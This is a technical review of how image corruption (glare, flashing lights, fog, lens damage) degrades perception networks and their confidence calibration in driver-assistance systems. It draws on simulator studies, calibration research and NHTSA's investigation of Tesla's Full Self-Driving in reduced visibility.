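An average loss of only 5 points can coincide with bad driving. Zhang and colleagues connected OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system used in real cars, to the simulator and ran it through eight of their scenes, five times each. They counted an illusion as successful if the car moved more than 0.285 m sideways within 2.5 seconds. Road damage had been the mildest category in the accuracy tests, but 92% of frames in the road-damage scenes met this criterion. In a scene with tyre marks, the car hit a wall.

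Zhang and colleagues found that LMDrive, a driving system built on a vision-language model, left its path in 77.5% of cases with illusions and 11.25% of cases without them. They chose only two scenes from each category and started the car 5 to 10 m before the illusion, so these rates don't apply to ordinary driving.

A further test used small wheeled robots on a physical model road, with overhead lamps to cast shadows and textured patches to imitate road damage. A robot steered by one of the lane detectors completed 32 of 40 runs without a collision when there were no illusions and 9 of 40 when there were. A robot controlled by vision-language models completed 23 and 4. Every half second, the first robot chose left, right or straight ahead using only the position of the lane in the image. The test shows that shadows and patches can mislead a network outside a simulator, but it does not show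 how a production car would respond, because a car that also used earlier lane positions might perform better.

Ceccarelli and Secci had found a similar mismatch between detection scores and driving. In the CARLA simulator, they tested a network that plans a path from one low-resolution camera image and the car's speed. They ran it 150 times with clean images and 150 times with each of 17 failures, about 80 hours of driving in all. The car had 4 collisions with clean images and 5 with a single dead pixel. The five worst failures were a black image, blur, noise, condensation and a scratched lens. The object detectors had tolerated most scratches, but the comparison is loose because the driving test used one scratch pattern and much smaller images.

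Blur and noise caused some of the driving network's worst failures, even though it had been trained on both. Training on a corruption evidently does not guarantee protection against it at every strength.

Whether a perception error does harm depends on what the car has to do next. Most collisions happened in turns, while the car generally avoided the vehicle in front of it. Some runs with a completely black image succeeded because the car was on a straight road with nothing in the way.

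### Flashing lights and lost frames

*PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) was prompted by 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit parked emergency vehicles. Investigators had identified driver distraction as a main cause. The paper studied whether the flashing lights, a corruption that changes several times a second, could also make a car harder for a network to detect.

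Researchers mounted red and blue emergency lights on a white Honda Civic and filmed it with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 seconds with them on. They ran four widely used detectors on every frame. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence that the object was a car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, it fluctuated, and for three of the four detectors it dropped below 0.4 at times. The confidence of one detector, SSD, was 0.98 in a frame without the lights and 0.03 in a frame with them.

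In a further test with blue lights, the confidence of all four detectors rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same rhythm recorded by a light sensor pointed at the lamp. Flare from each flash changes the colours of the car in the image, and confidence drops until the flash is over. Feldman and colleagues saw similar swings in confidence with seven driver-assistance cameras and a smartphone.

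In this case the corruption does lower the confidence score, but that may not help the vehicle. Once the score falls below the threshold, the planner receives neither the detection of the car nor its score.

The share of frames affected depended on the lights. Feldman and colleagues filmed 14 flash patterns with one of the cameras and ran Faster R-CNN, another of the four detectors, on the videos. The car scored above 0.9 in 90% of frames with blue lights, but below 0.4 in 20% of frames with red and blue lights. The lights had a greater effect in the dark. In videos filmed from 5 m away as night fell, Faster R-CNN's lowest score for a car with flashing lights was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in the dark, though 0.59 would still count as a detection at a threshold of 0.5.

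Average precision (AP) does not distinguish between scattered and consecutive misses, because it treats each frame separately. Suppose a detector misses a car in 20% of frames. If the misses are isolated, software that tracks objects over time can easily fill the gaps. If they instead occur in a row once per cycle of a light flashing 1.3 times a second, the detector loses the car for about 0.15 seconds at a time, during which a vehicle at 100 km/h travels about 4 m.

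Feldman and colleagues added three common tracking programs to Faster R-CNN, and none of them made up for the lost detections, although tracking should help with short gaps. They tested only a single one-minute video, so the result doesn't show that tracking usually fails to help.

The study does not explain the Tesla crashes. Feldman and colleagues used the Tesla's camera, but they had no access to its detection software and no footage from the crashes. They instead used four detectors trained on general photographs.

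### Which errors cause collisions?

Nascimento and colleagues injected errors into the planner's object list at a simulated junction. Missed vehicles were the most dangerous type of error on average, but the danger varied widely within error types. The table gives the odds of a collision relative to runs without an injected error.

| Injected error | Odds of a collision |
|---|---|
| First crossing car missed, or used for a ghost | × 6.1 |
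| Second crossing car missed, or used for a ghost | × 5.0 |
| Third crossing car missed, or used for a ghost | × 0.24 |
| Blind region 40° to 60° wide on the left | × 3.4 to 6.1 |
| Positions rotated 25° to the right | × 7.2 |
| Positions rotated 5° to the right | × 1.3, not significant |
| Positions rotated 5° to 25° to the left | × 0.5 to 1.0, not significant |
| Object list 0.58 seconds late | × 3.0 |
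| Object list 0.29 seconds late | × 0.65, not significant |

An error involving the first crossing car multiplied the odds of a collision by six, while the same kinds of error involving the third car made a collision less likely than it was with no error. Rotating every position by 25° was the most dangerous error in the table in one direction and nearly harmless in the other. Nascimento and colleagues attribute these differences to the timing of the cars and the layout of the junction, where all the traffic came from the left. Other speeds or starting positions would probably change which errors matter.

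Missing the first car would lower AP as much as missing the third. A correct object list that arrives half a second late would still get a perfect score. A network's AP on corrupted data is therefore only a rough guide to the danger, even if the corruption is realistic.

Persistent errors raised the odds of a collision more than intermittent ones did. When the software determined in every cycle, about every 15 milliseconds, whether to insert the error, the odds were 2.3 times the baseline. When it determined this once and applied the result to the whole run, the odds were 3.9 times the baseline, even though most of those runs contained no error.

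Nascimento and colleagues also report that every type of error reduced the closest distance between the car and other vehicles, even where collisions did not increase significantly. They interpret this as a hidden loss of safety, but their results do not support that interpretation well, because errors with a 1% probability shortened the distance by 1.6 m, nearly as much as the 1.8 m for errors with a 50% probability.

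The runs in which the software decided only once are even harder to explain. About 18% of them contained an error. The average closest distance without errors was 8.6 m, so even if the distance had dropped to zero in every run with an error, the average would have fallen by at most about 1.6 m. The reported fall is 1.7 m, so something else must have differed between the runs with the injection software on and those with it off.

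The collision figures do not have this problem. The odds of a collision were no higher than the baseline at probabilities of 1% and 5%, and 8.5 times the baseline at 50%, as one would expect if the errors caused the collisions.

### Synthetic and real corruption

Nearly all of these results come from artificial corruption, because researchers rarely have images of the same scene with and without a dirty lens. Ceccarelli and Secci laid semi-transparent pictures of dirt, scratches, raindrops and ice over finished photographs. They added flare at a random position and angle, whether or not the scene contained a bright light.

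Real flare is present before light reaches the image sensor, so it can saturate pixels and make the camera shorten its exposure, which darkens the rest of the image. Simulated flare laid over a finished photograph does not reliably reproduce either effect. Real flare could therefore be worse than simulated flare, or milder when the sun is well outside the view.

Ceccarelli and Secci's tests probably made stereo detectors look more robust than they are. They added flare to only one of the two cameras, and the detectors lost at most 13 points. Ceccarelli and Secci suggest that the other camera compensated. But a low sun shines into both cameras at once, so the second image would be no more reliable than the first.

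To compare their simulated scenes with real ones, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt four routes on the model road and took 50 frames from matching positions. One lane detector was 71.1% accurate in the simulator and 69.6% accurate on the model road. A hundred volunteers rated the simulated images almost as natural as the real ones, giving them 3.89 out of 5 compared with 3.98. However, a model road under lamps differs greatly from a street in the rain, and the ratings measure only how natural the images look to people.

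Zhang and colleagues also trained the same type of lane detector on three collections of real road images. Its F1 scores were between 77% and 97% on real test images from the same collections, but between 48% and 58% on the simulated test images. Further training on clean simulated images raised the simulated scores to between 63% and 68%. Those training images contained no illusions, so the improvement must have come from learning what the simulator's images look like. Part of a low score on simulated corruption can therefore be due to the simulator. This does not invalidate the losses in the main test, where the networks had trained on simulated images from the start, but the same illusions could reduce accuracy by more or less on a real road.

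Feldman and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training detectors on synthetic emergency lights and testing them on real YouTube videos. They added lights to about 27,500 night-time images in two ways. The first used a short program to draw random patches of red or blue noise. The second used a CycleGAN, a network that learns to turn one kind of image into another, trained on real footage of emergency vehicles. The table shows the share of detections that scored above 0.5.

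| Detector | Original | Trained with noise patches | Trained with CycleGAN lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 51% | 89% | 52% |
| Faster R-CNN | 71% | 91% | 85% |
| SSD | 47% | 27% | 13% |

Training on the crude patches worked better than training on the imitation of real footage for all three detectors, although both made SSD worse. Synthetic corruption that looks more realistic is not necessarily a better substitute for real corruption.

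Cleaning up the image before detection can make detection worse. Feldman and colleagues tested four existing methods of removing flare. With Faster R-CNN, all four lowered the share of detections above 0.5, from 71% to between 41% and 63%, even though such methods improve standard measures of image quality.

The researchers' own method combines a network that removes the flashes, a detector trained on the noise patches and the original detector. The flash remover and the retrained detector together raised the share of confidence scores above 0.5 to 100% for YOLOv3 and 95% for Faster R-CNN, but only to 56% for SSD. These tests measured how confident the detectors were about cars in videos of emergency vehicles. They did not count detections of objects that weren't there, so some of the improvement may have come from a detector becoming more confident about everything.

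The measurements by Ceccarelli and Secci, Zhang and colleagues, and Feldman and colleagues all concern cameras. They cannot be used to estimate how much accuracy lidar and radar networks lose, because those networks process different data that are corrupted in different ways.

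## Does a network's confidence fall when its answers become wrong?

A perception network's confidence often falls when its input is corrupted, but it may fall less than accuracy does, and an object the network misses has no confidence score. Whether the score can warn of errors depends on how the network computes it and on the kind of mistake the corruption causes.

### Where a confidence score comes from

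For each possible object, the last layer of a typical detector computes a raw number for each class, such as "car". This number is called a logit. A fixed formula, the sigmoid, converts the logit ℓ into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−ℓ))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.50, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of 4 gives 0.98.

Training uses labelled images to adjust the network so that boxes around real cars score closer to 1 and all others score closer to 0. The score therefore reflects how strongly an input resembles the patterns that went with cars in those images. If the training images were all clean, the network was never penalised for giving a high score to an image washed out by glare. It still scores such an image, and the score can be high or low.

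This calculation does not measure how unfamiliar the input is. If corruption weakens the edges and colours that the network associates with cars, the score will probably fall. If those patterns survive, or the corruption creates them, the score can be high. For example, a sharp reflection of a cyclist in a shop window may score as highly as a real cyclist.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a network's detections into bins by confidence, for example all those between 0.8 and 1.0. For each bin, they take the gap between the mean confidence and the share of detections that are correct. They then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its number of detections:

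ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |mean confidence in bin b − share correct in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of detections in bin b and n is the total.

Suppose a detector outputs 1,000 detections on a set of foggy images, and they fall into two bins.

| Confidence | Detections | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 600 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 400 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
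| All | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.25, or 25%. Software that treated the scores as accurate would predict 150 wrong detections, but there are 400.

The ECE formula ignores the sign of each gap, so it does not show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of how detectors perform in unfamiliar conditions, notes that both can happen, and that the calibration error can differ between classes, object sizes and parts of the image. An overconfident detector gives high scores to badly placed boxes and to objects that are not there, while an underconfident one gives low scores to real objects, which the software may then discard.

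### Missed objects have no score

The ECE is summed over detections only, so a missed object belongs to no bin and cannot raise the error. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) uses a version designed for object detection, which has the same limit.

Calibration can therefore improve while detection gets much worse. Suppose thicker fog reduces the output in the example to 100 detections, all with a confidence of 0.90, and 90 of them are correct. The ECE falls from 25% to zero, but the detector now finds 90 real objects instead of 600.

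The average score on the road can mislead for the same reason. Suppose a detector gives four cars scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60 in clear air, a mean of 0.79. In fog, the scores fall to 0.90, 0.80, 0.45 and 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, software discards the last two, so the mean score in the object list rises to 0.85 even though every car's score has fallen.

### Calibration studies under corruption

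*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), a well-known early study by Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, tested several methods of estimating uncertainty on data that differed more and more from the training data, including photographs with increasingly severe corruption. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the difference grew, and good calibration on clean data did not guarantee it on corrupted data. The study tested classifiers, which assign a label to a whole input, so it did not cover missed objects.

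Newer classifiers show the same pattern. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) tested image classifiers at five levels of corruption. Calibration error rose steadily with severity for every method, including the paper's own, and the standard methods did particularly badly on images with added noise.

Most of these methods leave the network unchanged and correct its scores afterwards. The simplest, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a constant T. Developers choose T so that the scores match the share of correct answers on a set of labelled images. With T = 2, a logit of 4 becomes 2 and the score drops from 0.98 to 0.88. Developers normally choose T using clean images, so a car would apply the same correction in fog as in sunshine.

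Correcting a network's confidence can also make its answers less accurate. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, using images with noise, blur, fog, compression or altered brightness. Under strong corruption, one correction method changed 11.1% of the labels and lowered the score for overlap with the true labels from 68.2% to 57.7%. Another method left the labels unchanged and still improved most measures of calibration.

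Beemelmanns and colleagues studied two detectors that output three-dimensional boxes, one using six cameras and the other a lidar. They fitted each correction on clean data, then tested it on separate clean data and on data with simulated corruption at three levels of severity. They simulated snow, fog and motion blur for both sensor types, excess brightness and darkness for the cameras, and missing beams, missing points and misalignment for the lidar. The table shows the calibration errors, averaged over ten object classes and over detection thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60.

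| Correction | Camera, clean | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, clean | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Temperature scaling, one T for all classes | 7.9% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 15.8% |
| Isotonic regression, fitted to each class | 3.0% | 7.4% | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| Isotonic regression with a familiarity measure | 3.0% | 7.2% | 1.8% | 6.9% |

Isotonic regression replaces each score with the share of correct detections found at similar scores in the fitting data. It reduced calibration error the most, but corruption more than doubled the corrected camera detector's error and nearly quadrupled the corrected lidar detector's. Both corrected detectors were still better calibrated on corrupted data than the uncorrected ones were on clean data. Beemelmanns and colleagues write that corruption brings the error left by the standard corrections close to the uncorrected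 error. This matches the results for the camera detector with a single correction for all classes, but not the results for corrections fitted to each class.

Their own addition, the familiarity measure, estimates how closely the network's internal description of an object resembles those of correctly detected objects in the training data, and adjusts the score accordingly. When the correction was already fitted to each class, the measure lowered the error on corrupted data by only about 0.2 percentage points, although it seems a natural remedy for a score that takes no account of unfamiliar input. It helped more when one isotonic correction was used for all classes, reducing the lidar detector's error from 15.7% to 10.0%.

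The error also varied widely between corruptions, which the averages don't show. With isotonic regression fitted to each class, the camera detector's error ranged from 5.9% in fog to 9.1% in excess brightness. The lidar detector's error ranged from 4.4% with missing points to 11.0% with misalignment.

The familiarity measure also failed on misalignment in a second test. Both detectors estimate a margin of error for each object's position. If these margins are accurate, the 80% margin contains the true position 80% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. Beemelmanns and colleagues averaged the difference between the stated and actual percentages. For a misaligned lidar, the average difference was 8.2% with no correction, 7.6% with ordinary temperature scaling and 8.9% with the familiarity measure added. The measure probably failed because a car recorded in the wrong place still looks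 like a car, so the network's description of it remains familiar.

These corruptions were simulated, and real ones may affect calibration differently. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) notes that a calibration correction fitted to randomly altered images works only to the extent that the alterations resemble the conditions in which the network is later used.

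### Calibration and the ability to spot mistakes

A network can be well calibrated even if its confidence scores don't show which answers are wrong. Suppose it answers 100 questions, gets 60 right and reports a confidence of 0.60 every time. Its calibration error is zero, but the 40 wrong answers have the same score as the 60 right ones.

A separate measure, AUROC, shows how well uncertainty scores distinguish wrong answers from right ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Perfect separation gives 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

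Mammen, Mammen and colleagues measured both properties in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026). They gave five vision-language models questions about driving scenes, first with clean images and then with simulated glare, fog, motion blur or patches of blur that imitate an obstructed lens. They calculated the calibration error from the models' confidence, but the AUROC from a separate uncertainty score, which combines how uncertain the model is between possible answers with how much its answer depends on the important parts of the image.

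The two measures diverged most clearly for DriveFusionQA-4B, a model trained to answer driving questions. The table shows its results on 1,117 questions about identifying, counting and comparing objects.

| Images | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 35.3% | 23.8% | 61.6% |
| Glare | 36.4% | 22.0% | 54.9% |
| Fog | 37.7% | 21.6% | 59.7% |
| Motion blur | 36.3% | 23.1% | 58.3% |
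| Lens obstruction | 37.2% | 23.3% | 59.3% |

Corruption did not worsen the model's accuracy or calibration error, but in every case it made the model worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Glare removed more than half of the model's advantage over guessing at this. With this number of questions, changes of one or two points could be due to chance, but the 6.7-point fall under glare is less likely to be.

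Most of the other models lost accuracy under glare, and we can estimate from the figures from Mammen and colleagues whether their confidence fell too. If a model is overconfident in every confidence bin, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. If it is underconfident in some bins, its mean confidence is lower than that sum, so the estimates in the next table are upper limits.

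| Model | Accuracy, clean → glare | Estimated mean confidence, clean → glare | AUROC, clean → glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% → 30% | 92% → 93% | 67% → 60% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38% → 30% | 93% → 93% | 64% → 55% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45% → 37% | 74% → 78% | 65% → 52% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35% → 36% | 59% → 58% | 62% → 55% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50% → 45% | 69% → 67% | 52% → 55% |

Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell by about 13 points, while its confidence apparently stayed above 90%. This is close to a pure silent failure, although the model was badly overconfident on clean images too. Alpamayo, which NVIDIA designed to drive as well as answer questions, was the exception on AUROC. Its AUROC was barely better than chance on clean images and rose under all four corruptions, reaching 60.5% with an obstructed lens.

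Corruption had less effect on another set of questions, taken from French driving-theory tests. No corruption lowered any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 points. Every model's AUROC was between 49% and 57%. Even on clean images, confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so corruption could not make this much worse.

Mammen and colleagues also tried enhancing the parts of an image that the model attends to most. On the theory questions, this raised Alpamayo's accuracy by about 7 to 8 points, but its calibration error and AUROC both got worse, so its confidence became a less reliable guide to whether an answer was correct.

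### Plausible answers without a picture

A model that doesn't rely on the image can keep its accuracy when the image is corrupted. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested this with the DriveBench benchmark by giving 12 vision-language models driving questions with clean images, corrupted images (15 kinds of corruption), and completely black images.

Some of the questions were about what a particular road user was doing and had three answer choices, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time. The table shows accuracy on these questions for five of the models.

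| Model | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

GPT-4o did as well with a black image as with a clear one. This is partly because the questions specified which camera had recorded the object and where it was in the image. A model that knows how traffic usually moves can make a good guess from those details. The other three models at the bottom of the table did much worse without a picture.

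Xie and colleagues scored the models' answers but not the models' confidence in them. Their results still matter for interpreting confidence scores, because if an answer comes mostly from the wording of the question, the model's confidence may also depend on the wording and stay the same when the camera fails.

When the question mentioned the corruption, some models replied that they could not determine the answer from the image, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 4 to 14 points for 14 of the 15 corruptions. Xie and colleagues conclude that the models are aware of corruption but rarely mention it unprompted. These results are not strong evidence for that conclusion, because the wording of the question alone could have made the models more cautious.

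Asking the models to identify the corruption is a better test. Qwen2-VL-7B answered 77% of questions about weather correctly but only 23% of questions about sensor failures, some of which asked how many cameras had failed. A model that can recognise snow may therefore still fail to recognise a broken sensor.

The models in DriveBench are old. Most of the newer models that Mammen and colleagues tested lost accuracy on the object questions under glare, which suggests that they were using the image. But none of the four corruptions in that study removed the image completely, so the study does not show how those models would answer if a camera went black.

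### When confidence does fall

Object detectors provide the best evidence that confidence can respond to bad conditions. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph (*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, 2026). They varied the cloud, rain, fog and position of the sun, and partly hid the sign in some runs. They ran five detectors on the camera images and averaged their confidence in the sign, counting any score below 0.20 as zero.

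At this speed, the car needs about 26 m to stop on a dry road. Vassilev and colleagues considered a run safe if average confidence reached 0.75 before the car came within that distance of the sign and did not fall below it afterwards. In clear weather with nothing in front of the sign, confidence met this standard comfortably and kept rising as the car approached. The YOLOv8 detector became less confident as the fog thickened, whether or not something was hiding the sign. Of the weather conditions tested, fog and a low sun had the greatest effect.

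Confidence also fluctuated in harder scenes. In one run with heavy rain, fog, a low sun and a tree partly covering the sign, average confidence was 0.70 at the stopping distance. It rose above 0.75 at about 20 m, then dropped again and did not stay high until about 8 m.

In a run with the sun directly ahead, confidence swung even more, from 0.40 at the stopping distance to 0.82 at 20 m and back to 0.40 at 17 m. This run does not isolate the effect of glare, because the researchers had also changed the sign's colour, contrast and texture. With the same sign in clear daylight, confidence at those distances was 0.40, 0.60 and 0.42, so the altered sign alone was enough to make confidence unstable, and glare raised the peak.

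Vassilev and colleagues saw two similar failures on a real road when a person stood in front of a stop sign, which is an obstruction rather than data corruption. The confidence score fell in one case and never appeared in the other.

In a run at 10 mph, average confidence was above 0.75 from about 28 m away, but at about 10 m it dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 before recovering by 7 m. The vehicle needed about 6 m to stop. Software that kept a record of the sign could treat such a drop as suspicious, because a stop sign does not disappear as a car approaches.

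In a run at 25 mph, average confidence in detecting the sign was about zero until the vehicle was within its stopping distance of 19 m, and it reached 0.75 only at about 13 m. All five detectors missed the sign, so checking for disagreement between them would not have helped either. The researchers could plot a confidence of zero because they knew there was a sign, but the vehicle would have received the same output at an empty roadside.

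### When the vehicle can use the signal

A fall in confidence is most useful when the vehicle has already detected the object clearly and the corruption then weakens its image. The low score also has to reach software that can act on it. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 still reports an object whose score drops from 0.95 to 0.60, and the vehicle can respond to the lower score by slowing down. If the score drops to 0.40, as could happen with the flashing emergency lights that Feldman and colleagues studied, the detector discards the object, and the software receives neither the object nor its low score.

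A vehicle could keep a high threshold for braking decisions and send the low-scoring boxes to a monitor. This would not help with an object that produces no box, for example because saturation has erased it from the image.

Confidence is also a poor indicator of error when the object still looks normal, as with clear reflections, misaligned sensors and sharp images that arrive late.

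## What do crashes, recalls and track tests show?

Production cars have failed to react to other road users in glare, fog and dust, and have warned their drivers too late or not at all. Others have braked for objects that weren't in their way. Crash investigations, recalls and track tests document these failures but rarely show what happened inside the perception software, so it is often unclear whether corrupted data caused the error.

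### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

The most relevant case is a US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system that needs a human supervisor. FSD detects the road, vehicles and pedestrians using only cameras.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024. Carmakers must report certain crashes involving automated driving features to NHTSA. Four of Tesla's reports described crashes that happened after a car entered an area of poor visibility with FSD engaged. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) gives sun glare, fog and airborne dust as examples of what reduced visibility. One of the cars killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury. *The NHTSA is looking at the safety of Tesla's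 Full Self-Driving system*, from Green Car Reports, places the fatal crash in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002. Jalopnik described this as the agency's highest level of investigation and often the final step before a recall (*NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*). NHTSA opened the analysis with a second document titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The table compares the two documents.

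| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 4 | 9, plus 6 possibly related incidents to analyse |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Vehicles with FSD | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Alleged defect | FSD does not react appropriately to reduced visibility | FSD does not detect that its perception is degraded and warn the driver appropriately |

The later vehicle count includes newer model years. Both counts cover every vehicle equipped with FSD, whether or not it has ever had a problem.

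NHTSA first asked whether FSD could handle poor visibility, and now asks whether FSD can detect when it is failing to do so. This change in the alleged defect matters more than the change in the numbers because the question now concerns silent failures.

### Tesla's degradation detection system

Tesla's driver assistance used radar as well as cameras until mid-2021, when the company began switching to cameras alone. It then added a degradation detection system, meant to alert the driver when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras. Drivers cannot see how well the cameras are working in such conditions, although they can usually see the conditions themselves.

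NHTSA's findings about this monitor are in the document that closed the preliminary evaluation, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the monitor failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA did not say how many crashes fell into each group. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions with a missing or late alert. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

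These crashes are the closest publicly documented cases to silent perception failure in a production car. The car's list of detected objects was wrong, and the alarm came too late to use or not at all. However, NHTSA describes its findings as concerns and has not concluded that the vehicles have a safety defect. It also has not published the confidence scores, so nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can check whether they fell before the crashes.

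The monitor may also be a trained network. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla about two versions, called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", including how much training data was used, how many examples contain fog, glare or dust, how often the monitor is right or wrong, and what score triggers it. If the monitor is a network trained on camera images, it could fail in unfamiliar conditions for the same reasons as the detector it checks.

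### Updates, photon counting and a quieter alert

Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It would not necessarily have prevented those three, because an earlier alert can still come too late.

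NHTSA is concerned about the system both as first deployed and as later updated. In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it.

Tesla made a much stronger claim on an earnings call in April 2025, when it said that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminated the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description, test results and a list of the vehicles that have this capability. It has also asked whether the capability would have improved detection in each crash.

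The phrase probably means that the network receives raw values from the image sensor instead of a processed image. Using raw values could help, because an image signal processor compresses the range of brightness and may discard faint differences that the sensor recorded. But it would not undo saturation or remove the veiling glare that the lens adds. The claim that it eliminates the problem therefore needs strong evidence, and Tesla's statement on the call included none.

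In 2024, another Tesla update made the "FSD Degraded" alert less noticeable by changing its colour from red to yellow and removing its chime. A driver looking away from the display can miss a silent alert. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made the change and for any studies of the effect on safety, but has not linked the change to a particular crash.

NHTSA is also considering what drivers expected. It wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD could not handle the conditions, or that they were responsible for stepping in. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Musk replied to a post about FSD's trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight, writing that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

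The letter also mentions an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only perception, and has asked for the emails, tests and technical reports behind it. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a safety benefit in radar, but it is weak evidence without the document's contents.

### Where the investigation stands

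NHTSA's letter of 2 July 2026 contained 24 requests, with answers due on 12 August. Tesla asked for six more weeks on eight of them, including those about photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the details of each crash. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those eight to 23 September.

The investigation was still open the following month, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. An earlier NHTSA investigation, of Tesla's older Autopilot system, ended with a recall. NHTSA upgraded that investigation to an engineering analysis in 2022, and according to its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla filed the recall in December 2023 after discussions with the agency. The recall covered about 2 million vehicles, but it dealt with the controls meant to keep drivers engaged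 and did not establish why the cars had failed to detect particular objects.

A crash on 13 October 2026 in Fairfield, California, prompted the Digital Trends article. A Tesla drove through a freeway closure marked with cones, flares and emergency lights and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Feldman and colleagues had shown that flashing emergency lights can make a detector lose a parked car, but investigators had not confirmed that the lights affected the Tesla's cameras, or even that FSD was active.

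### The Williston crash

In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry's trailer as the lorry turned across its path, killing the car's driver. The car did not brake or give a collision warning. Tesla said at the time that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky. This account makes corrupted vision a plausible explanation, but the evidence does not establish it as the cause.

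The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave a different explanation, finding that Tesla had not designed the system to detect vehicles crossing the car's path. The system might therefore have missed the lorry even with a perfect image. That would make the failure a limit of the design rather than a result of corruption or poor contrast caused by the bright sky.

Both accounts describe a silent failure, but the remedies differ. A monitor that recognises glare would help in the first case but not in the second, because nothing was wrong with the data.

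The car also had radar, which did not trigger the brakes either. Tesla began removing radar in 2021, which took away a source of information, but having radar does not guarantee that a car will stop for an object the camera misses.

The NTSB blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the car's driver for inattention due to overreliance on automation. It also found that Tesla's design had allowed the car's driver to disengage from driving for long periods. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected his hands on the steering wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

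### Recalls for misleading radar reflections

Ford recalled about 37,000 F-150 pickup trucks in 2015 because they could brake with nothing in front of them. When a pickup with adaptive cruise control overtook a large, highly reflective lorry, its radar could wrongly place the lorry in the pickup's own lane. In the same year, Toyota recalled about 31,000 Toyota and Lexus cars that could also brake unnecessarily, because their radar could wrongly detect a steel joint or plate in the road as an obstacle.

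The first error is a misplaced object, and the second is close to a ghost, because the steel was real but not an obstacle. In both cases the radar was working, and the system braked in response to a strong reflection.

Learned perception was probably not the cause. Production radars of that period generally detected objects with hand-written signal processing, such as fixed thresholds and rules for assigning an object to a lane. Classical software can therefore fail silently too, but it is usually easier to correct because engineers can find and change the rule that produced the error. A trained network has no single rule for reflective lorries that engineers can change, and retraining it on more examples may alter its behaviour elsewhere.

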